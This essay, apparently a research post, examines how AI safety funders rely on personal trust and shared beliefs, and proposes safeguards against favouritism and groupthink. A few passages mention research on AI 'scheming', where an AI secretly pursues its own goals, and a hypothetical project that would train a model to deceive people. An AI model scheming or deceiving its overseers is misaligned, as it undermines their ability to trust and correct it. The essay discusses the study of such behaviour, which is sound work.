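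How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage the worst projects do. A reply to Zhang from Manifund, a platform whose regrantors choose grants independently, compared two imaginary sets of 100 projects:

| | Great projects | Harmful projects | Projects that do nothing | Total if a funder supports all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harms | 1 × 1,000 | 4 × −100 | 95 | 600 |
| Severe harms | 2 × 1,000 | 3 × −1,000 | 95 | −1,000 |

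When the harms are mild, a check that stopped three of the four harmful projects would add 300 to the total, so it would be worth running only if it had less than a 30% chance of also stopping the great one. When the harms are severe, a check that stopped two harmful projects and one of the great ones would still be worth running, because it would raise the total from −1,000 to 0.

Manifund's commenter guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, which would favour light checks. Another reader objected that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do far more damage than it cost. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A funder has good reason to investigate someone who will handle dangerous information, and much less reason to investigate someone who wants to prove theorems for a year.

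### How agreement hides mistakes

Cremer accepts that agreement saves time, because people who share methods and priorities do not have to keep debating them. Her example is housemates who work together on a topic they all care about. But she thinks a movement with such ambitious aims will make mistakes and must be able to notice them.

Cremer distinguishes the assumptions that a group has examined from those that its members hold without examination, sometimes unknowingly. To expose an unexamined assumption, somebody must find an alternative plausible enough to need investigating, and others must take that person seriously. A group that selects for agreement will have fewer members who might do this, and those it has may keep quiet. Some members told Cremer that they shared her worries but had not spoken out for fear of losing respect or funding. The group still argues about small things,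 which reassures everyone that it welcomes criticism.

Suppose a funder's view of AI risk contains a serious error, and each of the funder's five advisers has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If they hold the same beliefs for the same reasons, the chance is close to 30%.

Cremer admits she has little data on how similar effective altruists' views are. Her best figures come from surveys about ethics. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. Effective altruists may have thought more clearly about ethics, or the movement may attract people who already think this way and reinforce their views. Either way, the figures don't measure how much effective altruists agree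 about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people concerned about AI risk have become an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They contend that the community's efforts to grow and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. As an illustration, they imagine a computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads forums about AI, and chooses a career in reducing its risks. In her spare time she reads safety papers that people post on the same forums.

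Such a student picks up her goals and beliefs together. A grantmaker who looks only for people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe may therefore find mostly people who learned what to expect from AI in the same places the grantmaker did. That makes their agreement weaker evidence for their beliefs, although it doesn't make the beliefs false.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an "epistemic monoculture". It proposes that researchers share their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help catch errors in published work, but it would do less for a critic who needs a grant before she can produce any work.

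The study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may show how shared beliefs affect research. Transformer describes a paper that compares this work with ape-language research from about 50 years ago, as a warning about confirmation bias. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the studies that report scheming, and they come from a close-knit community that expects human-level AI soon. The critics think the risk is serious, so they want more rigorous research.

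One person who replied to Cremer defended the movement's efficiency. This commenter argued that nearly every ethical theory implies that reducing the risk of human extinction is good, so people who work on it are more like an interest group than a body that will decide humanity's future. An interest group can reasonably prefer members who agree. This is a fair defence of choosing people who share the group's goals, but a poor one of choosing people who share its beliefs, because people who all want to prevent a catastrophe can still be wrong about what would cause one.

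### A researcher who rejects the funder's account of the main risk

Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research singled out the risk that AI systems could be misaligned. Suppose Mara, a capable and honest researcher, thinks this focus is mostly a mistake. She expects AI systems to do what people tell them, and fears that someone will use obedient systems to seize power. She asks a funder that worries mainly about misalignment for $500,000 to repeat, with stricter controls, the best-known experiments on scheming.

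If good values mean honesty, the applicant should do well. The funder needs to be confident of her honesty, because she has an opinion to defend and might be tempted to stop investigating as soon as the results support it. She could reassure a funder that has never met her by publishing her methods, and what would change her mind, before she starts.

How much weight the funder should give to Mara's care about avoiding harm depends on what she will do. She might take too few precautions against a danger she doesn't believe in. This matters little if she is testing models the public can already use. But if she plans to train a model to deceive people, the funder should ask how she will secure it, and can write the precautions into the grant.

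She also passes the test of shared goals, since she wants to prevent an AI catastrophe as much as the funder does. She would fail only if the funder defined its goal as preventing a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which would turn a disputed belief into a test of her values.

She fails a test of shared beliefs, but her disagreement is part of what makes the project worth funding. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 10% chance that she is right and, if she is, a 30% chance that her experiments would prove it. Proof would let the funder move $50 million away from a danger that does not exist. On average, the grant would redirect 0.1 × 0.3 × $50 million = $1.5 million, three times its cost. The grant would be worth less if her experiments might also convince the funder when she is wrong, which is another reason to insist on honesty and good controls.

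Mara's beliefs would matter more if she asked for more discretion. To fund the experiments, the funder only has to agree with her that they are a fair test. If it gave her $5 million without restrictions, she would probably spend most of it on a danger that the funder considers unlikely. If it hired her as a grantmaker, she would be far from Karnofsky's ideal of someone who decides as he would. So a funder has more reason to want agreement when it backs people than when it backs particular projects, and it can more easily support its critics through project grants.

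A funder that is unsure which approach will work has less reason to insist that applicants agree with it, even when it gives them freedom. Berger writes that when the AI safety field was very small, Coefficient Giving gave its early grantees there a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches.

Knowing grantmakers personally could help Mara. A grantmaker who had argued with her for years would know that she understands the case for worrying about misalignment and rejects it anyway, while a stranger might assume she had never heard it. But someone unconvinced by the field's main concern is less likely to spend years among the people who fund it.

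### What funders say about applicants who disagree

In its governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants it expected many strong candidates to hold views "that differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, who also disagree with one another. Open Philanthropy had used almost the same words in July 2025. The governance call also welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

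The same sentence included a warning that familiarity with the funder's broad perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances. Mara could easily meet that standard, because an applicant can understand a view without sharing it. She might find it harder to meet the call's test of "strategic judgment", which covers making good decisions under uncertainty, explaining one's reasoning openly and giving due weight to the size of a problem. These are reasonable criteria, but a reviewer who thinks misalignment is by far the biggest problem could see Mara's priorities as poor judgment.

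Open Philanthropy has also funded its critics. In 2023 it awarded prizes for work that challenged its views on AI, including a first prize of $50,000 for an essay arguing from financial markets that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. That grant is better evidence than the prizes that the funder will support people who might prove it wrong, because it pays for the time to do the research, while a prize rewards criticism that is already finished.

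Coefficient Giving's staff now spend more of their time seeking out projects. Stein-Perlman similarly advises new grantmakers to work out which projects should exist and then make them happen, but adds that most great ideas will come from their network. This may well lead to better projects than waiting for applications. But the funder's beliefs then influence which projects anyone proposes, and a critic like Mara may never get the chance to apply.

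Other funders could correct for this if they had different beliefs and enough money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 72% of the total for the funders it lists. Its estimates for 2026 imply that Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56%, mostly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more. Some of these funders have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn favours efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, while the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic includes preventing misuse among its main concerns. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million in 2026 and might be more sympathetic to Mara, but a funder that already shares her doubts about misalignment has less to learn from her experiments.

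## How a funder could find out whether its trust is deserved

After six years of arguments, the grantmaker will probably feel sure that she knows how good the theorist is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such a feeling should be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were excellent, but to their surprise they agreed about most things.

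Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-range political forecasts don't meet the first condition. In one long study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

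### How far grantmaking meets the conditions

Grantmaking probably offers some regular cues. Someone who has dropped two failed approaches is more likely to drop a third than someone who has never admitted a mistake. But feedback on grants comes slowly and is often hard to interpret. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a review of a small grants programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a grant to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. Seattle got a more interesting voting method, which may or may not be better, and the funder could not say whether the grant had succeeded. The success of a grant that produced a new definition of a goal in an AI system would be at least as hard to judge.

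A funder can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback if its own decisions affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A funder can similarly help cause the success or failure it predicts. If it gives a theorist it trusts a salary, introductions and the prestige of a grant, she may have a reputation three years later. A stranger it turned down may have taken a job in software by then, which the funder may see as evidence that he was never serious.

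An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Grantmakers who back people have most in common with the last two groups. However, Kahneman and Klein also stress that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A grantmaker may likewise be good at predicting who will finish a project, because she sees dozens of such outcomes, but bad at predicting which theory will matter, because she may never find out.

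A funder can't use her own confidence to judge whether her trust is deserved. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor, so weak and repetitive evidence, such as several endorsements that all come from one original opinion, makes them overconfident.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview, and felt he had come to know each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing. He believed the statistics but felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

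### Confidence from a useless interview

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) created the same illusion on purpose in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. They also gave the interviewers the student's previous grades and told them that these were the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers then predicted the grades of a second student, whom they had not met, using only that student's previous grades and some background information.

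The students' predictions correlated 0.61 with the actual grades when they had not interviewed the person and 0.31 when they had. Predictions based on previous grades alone would have correlated 0.65. The interviewers had apparently let pleasant but irrelevant details distract them from previous grades, the one fact that mattered.

Halfway through, some of the interviewees secretly stopped telling the truth. Instead, they answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers who received these effectively random answers agreed as readily as the others that they could infer a lot about the person, and their predictions were no less accurate.

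In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews. When the researchers revealed that half of the recordings contained random answers, the students still judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be genuine. Watching an interview did not make these students' predictions less accurate, although interviews did reduce accuracy in the first two experiments combined. In a third experiment, participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

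The interviewers felt they had learned something even after hearing nonsense, so the grantmaker's sense of having learned something is very weak evidence that she has. The experiments don't show that she has learned nothing, because a 20-minute chat between students is very different from six years of technical argument. The students also ignored an excellent predictor, and nobody has one for alignment theorists.

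A funder can test with little extra work whether talking to applicants improves her judgment. Before she meets an applicant, she could read the written work and record a probability that the project will succeed, then record a second one after they talk. After a few dozen grants, she could compare both sets of probabilities with the outcomes. If the second set is no more accurate, the many hours she spent on these conversations mostly reassured her without improving her predictions.

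### What funders have published about their own accuracy

Open Philanthropy's staff kept records of roughly this kind. They attached probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether a grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. In 2022 the organisation published a study of the forecasts that had come due. It reported that they were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events that staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. It also warned that staff had usually scored their own forecasts and that the scored forecasts were not a random sample.

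Few funders have examined themselves this openly, but a grantmaker can be well calibrated and still know very little. If three grants in ten succeed, a grantmaker who cannot tell one applicant from another can be perfectly calibrated by giving every grant a 30% chance. The forecasts also concern events that staff can check. A grantmaker may predict accurately whether a theorist will publish three papers without knowing whether the papers will be worth reading.

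A funder with such records could still look for favouritism by comparing forecasts about applicants the forecaster knew with forecasts about those she did not. If her 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time for strangers but only 55% of the time for acquaintances, she would be expecting too much of the people she knows. Around 80 independent forecasts about acquaintances would usually be enough to reveal a gap that large. The funder would need someone other than the forecaster to score the forecasts, since a person who overrates a friend's prospects may also overrate the friend's results.

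Funders more often defend their judgment by pointing to successes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) says that organisations such as Coefficient Giving, his former employer, have a strong record of seeding valuable projects that would not otherwise have happened. His best-known example comes from Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

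This looks like an excellent grant, and it supports Berger's point that many of the organisation's most important grantees did not look impressive at first. It is much weaker evidence of how well the funder chooses. If a funder made 200 small grants by lottery, and each had a 1% chance of becoming something like MATS, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such success (1 − 0.99^200). The funder could then tell the same story. To learn whether the actual funder chooses better than a lottery, we would need to know how many similar grants it made in those years, what became of them, and what became of the projects it declined.

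We also can't tell from the MATS story whether personal trust played any part, because the grantmaker may have known the students for years or may have met them through an application. Either way, the grant is some evidence in favour of funding unproven people, which a funder can do with strangers. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes he knows about are too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but readers would have to take grantmakers' own word that their judgment is good.

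Funders have also looked for good grants they were missing. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organisation's work there. But when its staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent, "shovel-ready" grants they found. This is mild evidence against the idea that there are many excellent researchers whom funders don't know. It is only mild because Open Philanthropy's own staff decided what counted as excellent, and because someone who expects a rejection may never turn an idea into a proposal.

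### Comparing acquaintances and strangers at the margin

In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, they did not differ meaningfully from the students the school had preferred. They dropped out no more often, did as well in their courses and with patients, and earned as many honours, so the interviews had apparently not helped the school choose better students.

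A funder could run a more targeted version to test whether it favours people it knows:

1. Before each decision, the grantmakers record their ties to the applicant and give the application a score.
2. The funder picks out the grants that only just passed, and divides them into acquaintances and strangers.
3. Some years later, specialists who do not know which group a grantee belonged to rate what each one produced, with names removed.
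4. The funder compares the two averages.

The comparison has to use grants that barely passed, because overall averages can mislead, as the earlier model of noisy signals showed. If, among these grants, the recipients the funder knew did worse than the strangers, the funder has been funding people it knows who fall short of its standard. If the strangers did worse, it has been too generous to strangers or too strict with people it knows.

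Some funders already collect part of the data. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a principal investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold. That threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. Grants that scored between 2.9 and 3.2 would suit the comparison well.

Unfortunately, few funders make enough grants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level of significance, a funder needs roughly this many grants in each group:

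*n* = 7.85 × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / *D*²,

where *D* is the gap between the groups' averages and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the ratings within them. In the earlier model, the biased grantmaker's weakest acquaintances had an expected quality 0.25 below that of the weakest strangers, and the variances at the bar were 0.5 and 0.8. The funder would need about 163 borderline grants in each group, even if the specialists never made a mistake. If their ratings had an error variance of 1, it would need about 415. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to 21 recipients in its whole April 2019 round. Several funders could pool their records, but even then only large biases would show up. With a gap of 0.5, about 104 in each group would do.

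The numbers are worse for a hits-based funder, which cares less about the average grant than about the rare one that produces a success like MATS. MATS took years to develop, and by the time a funder knows whether its trust was deserved, different people will be making the decisions.

Funding also helps people succeed. This would ruin a comparison between funded acquaintances and rejected strangers, but it does less damage here because both groups received money. The funder should still record whether its friends get larger grants, more advice or a second chance, since these could also affect their results. To measure what the money itself achieved, the funder could choose among borderline applicants by lottery and follow the losers too, much as the researchers in Amravati did with small businesses. The funder would sometimes turn away someone it slightly preferred, but this should matter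 little if the applications are truly borderline.

Keeping the ratings blind would be difficult in a field this small, because anyone qualified to rate a paper in agent foundations may recognise the author from the first page. The funder can ask specialists to say when they recognise an author, and check whether the result changes without those ratings. A deeper problem, which the funder can't remove, is that specialists in alignment theory disagree about what good work is, so the test would work best for experimental research, where personal trust is least necessary.

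The comparison is worth preparing for because recording scores and personal ties takes almost no effort. But a funder that starts today will wait years for an unclear answer. Until then, it has to choose safeguards by thinking about which errors each one could correct.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing a personal tie doesn't by itself correct any error in the friend's judgment, but it lets someone else adjust for the error if they know roughly how much to adjust. Recusal goes further by removing the friend's vote, but it also loses what the friend knows.

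The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have publicly debated when a manager should step aside because of a personal tie to an applicant. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a forum discussion that followed the fund's August 2019 round, one manager expected to have a more formal policy by the next round. A fund manager has also said he thinks a manager should definitely step aside for a romantic partner, very likely for a housemate or someone tied to them by employment, and probably for a close friend. For other relationships, he thinks the default should be to disclose the tie and carry on. By that standard, Habryka would very likely not have been the main advocate for his housemate Connor Flexman.

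The standard may be too lenient about co-authors. Two researchers who write papers together but work for different employers only have to disclose the collaboration, unless they are also close friends. In Spain, co-authors and advisers were among the evaluators whose favouritism outweighed the value of what they knew. An intellectual partnership may bias a judgment about research at least as much as a romance or a shared house does, since praising a co-author's ideas often means praising one's own. People in the field tend to treat romance and shared houses as the serious conflicts because they are more embarrassing.

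In the same discussion, a commenter noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported in its last two rounds had little or no presence online. Alex Turner was one of two exceptions. The commenter would have chosen people who left interesting comments on LessWrong, but admitted that this preference came from knowing the community mostly through its websites. Recusal would not correct this kind of error, because if all the managers meet people in the same places, the one who replaces an applicant's friend will overlook the same people.

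Recusal also harms some applicants. Astral Codex Ten's programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the others had great ideas, and that the programme declined some of them because of "complicated conflicts of interest". A larger funder can let an uninvolved colleague decide, but a small funder with no such colleague can avoid favouring a friend only by treating the friend unfairly.

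### Several recommenders

Asking several people to judge an application reduces the effect of one person's friendship, but it helps less if they share the same mistakes. If each recommender's error has variance *E*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*, then the average of *n* recommenders has an error variance of

*E* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *n*).

In the earlier model, four independent reviews cut the variance from 4 to 1. If the reviews had a correlation of 0.5, four would cut it only to 2.5, and even a thousand would leave it above 2.

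The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several recommenders, and some of its feedback shows how their judgments can become correlated. One recommender told a rejected policy group that, not being a Washington insider, the recommender had mainly deferred to people there. That was honest and probably sensible, but other recommenders may have consulted the same people.

Funders also have to decide how to combine opinions. Suppose three managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score an application 5, 2 and 1. It fails because the average, 2.67, is below the 2.9 threshold. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, where evaluators take turns giving out money, one evaluator who rated it highly could fund it alone. Averaging protects better against a manager who overrates a friend, but it makes a committee more likely to reject an unusual idea that most of its members overlook. A funder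 could combine the two methods by letting one person approve a grant alone only when that person has no close tie to the applicant.

### Regranting

Regranting gives many people their own budgets, so funding isn't limited to the people one grantmaker knows. Zvi doesn't use the word, but he argues for the same idea when he says people should give where they have local knowledge, especially if a project is hard for others to understand. A donor who knows that nobody else has heard of a project also has less reason to fear adverse selection.

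According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,400, and a large funder would find it hard to justify investigating grants that small. Manifund also publishes the regrantors' reasoning, so later donors can see who chose well.

Twenty-two regrantors reach many more people than one only if they know different people. Imagine again a field of 200 researchers in which each funder knows 40. If the regrantors' circles were unrelated, the chance that none of them knew a given researcher would be 0.8^22, or less than 1%. If they all knew the same 40, it would still be 80%. A funder that wants regranting to reach strangers should therefore pick regrantors who don't know each other, including some in places where it has no contacts. This means trusting people it knows less well, and it will sometimes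 lose money as a result.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can only consider researchers nominated by experts because it has too few people to evaluate applications, though it plans to invite public proposals. Nomination saves a lot of time, but it corrects none of the errors that come from relying on acquaintance, because a researcher still has to know a nominator, and the nominator risks nothing if the work turns out badly.

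### Rewards for accuracy

A funder could change that by paying referees according to how accurate they were. In the Indian study of small businesses, payments nearly eliminated favouritism. The payment has to be designed so that honesty pays best. For example, a funder could ask a referee for the probability *p* that a grantee will finish a working prototype within a year, and later pay

$100 × (1 − (*outcome* − *p*)²),

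where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A referee who privately believes that the chance is 40% can expect $76 if he says so. If he says 80% to help his friend, he can expect only $60.

The referee would lose $16 by exaggerating, while his friend might gain a $100,000 grant. To outweigh the temptation to help his friend, the funder would have to pay him much more for accuracy or make his record matter to his career, for instance by letting him direct more money if his forecasts prove accurate. Scored forecasts work only for outcomes observable within a reasonable time. They would discourage deliberate exaggeration about experimental work but do little about a referee who sincerely overrates a friend, at least until he had seen his own bad scores.

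### Money reserved for strangers

A funder could make sure it learns about people outside its circle by reserving part of its budget for applicants with no tie to its staff. None of the measures above guarantees this. Suppose it reserves a tenth, and grants to strangers achieve 20% less per dollar than its other grants. The reserve would reduce its total impact by 2%. In exchange, the funder would meet people it could fund again later with better information, and collect the data needed for the comparison at the margin. If grants to strangers did better, it would have found a serious mistake while risking only a tenth of its budget.

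Such a reserve would resemble the 10% of a portfolio that Karnofsky's 50/40/10 rule left to the program officer. The funder would need honest records of its staff's ties, and Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest lists already provided these by 2025. It would also need time to investigate people it knows nothing about, and in this field grantmakers' time is scarcer than money. Staff could still defeat the purpose by picking strangers who went to the right university and use the right vocabulary.

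### Reviews in public

Another way to help strangers is to let everyone see the applications. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of projects and people working to reduce existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Brooks complains that insider networks hide most opportunities from new donors, and that experienced grantmakers share their candid views only in private. On the platform, reviewers publish their favourite projects with reasons, and anyone can comment. Over time, a person with good judgment could build a public record as an evaluator without first making personal connections.

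The platform opened its first round in June 2026, with $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) explains that three named reviewers judge the applications, most of which are public, and that $100,000 of the money goes to the best commenters to give away. Grantees must post brief public updates every quarter. This rule may prove the most useful, because it will let outsiders compare what reviewers said with what grantees did.

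One reader warned that in a public discussion reviewers might give too much weight to the first few comments or to names they recognised, and suggested collecting their views privately before showing them the discussion. Brooks agreed, and said the team had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for this round. That was probably a mistake, because collecting private scores first takes little effort, and without them nobody can tell whether three reviewers agreed independently or two of them followed the third.

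Brooks himself listed other dangers in reply to a reader. Poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants might learn to game the platform or treat it as a popularity contest. A well-liked applicant with many friends in the field can collect endorsements much faster than a stranger. The budgets for commenters reward persuading the organisers now, since nobody will know for some time which comments were right.

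### Scoring applications against written criteria

In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI safety funders had skipped a more ordinary safeguard. Most charities and governments that give grants tell applicants in advance what they want, score each application against written criteria, and explain the result. He had helped run such a process for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. When something could not be counted, he and his colleagues wrote a detailed description of what they were looking for and averaged the ratings of independent judges.

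He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. He argued that they could not have learned from results either, because in AI governance the result that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, and once it does, it is too late to improve. This restates Kahneman and Klein's second condition. He thought grantmakers had therefore done what felt comfortable, funding researchers like themselves and sometimes taking the advice of inexperienced friends over that of experienced outsiders. Written criteria would not stop a grantmaker from favouring a friend who did not meet them, but she would have to lie to do it, and most people who work for charities dislike lying.

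He had an interest in the matter, because several of these funders had recently declined to support his group, which shut down for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had told him that it doubted the group's political skills and didn't think the group's lobbying record was strong enough. He objected that it gave no scores or benchmarks. The case for written criteria doesn't depend on whether he was right that funders neglected advocacy.

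Grantmakers gave him several answers. One said that advocates would chase whatever the funder counted, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. He replied that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants do not make food less safe by trying to pass inspections. Another doubted that any functional fund in the world used formal criteria, which is hard to defend because he had linked to several examples. This grantmaker also made the better point that the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, though each manager could still write down their own criteria. A third had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think this was too hard to estimate and that grantmakers could only make their best guesses.

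Others questioned his remedy of hiring experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations. Such people could check budgets and manage a portfolio, but they would lack context. A funder that wants to start new organisations would need staff who know what the field is missing.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to decide what earns points. People who fund homeless shelters know from long experience that beds and health insurance matter. If alignment theorists can't agree on what good work looks like, a score sheet will only reflect the opinions of whoever wrote it. It could put a precise number on a weak judgment without improving it.

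Some evidence suggests, however, that consistency helps even when nobody knows the right weights. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians read personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, worked out statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied the resulting formulas to new cases. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians whose judgments they were based on. They used no extra information, but they applied the same weights every time, while the clinicians varied from one case to the next.

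A funder could build a formula like this from its own past decisions, without waiting to learn which grants worked. Its staff would rate old applications on a handful of qualities, excluding whether they knew the applicant, and the funder would see which ratings best predicted the staff's decisions. Then it could look at the applicants whom staff had treated much better than the formula predicted. If most were friends of the grantmaker, either she knew something the ratings missed or was doing her friends a favour. The funder couldn't tell which from the formula, but it would know whose results to check first.
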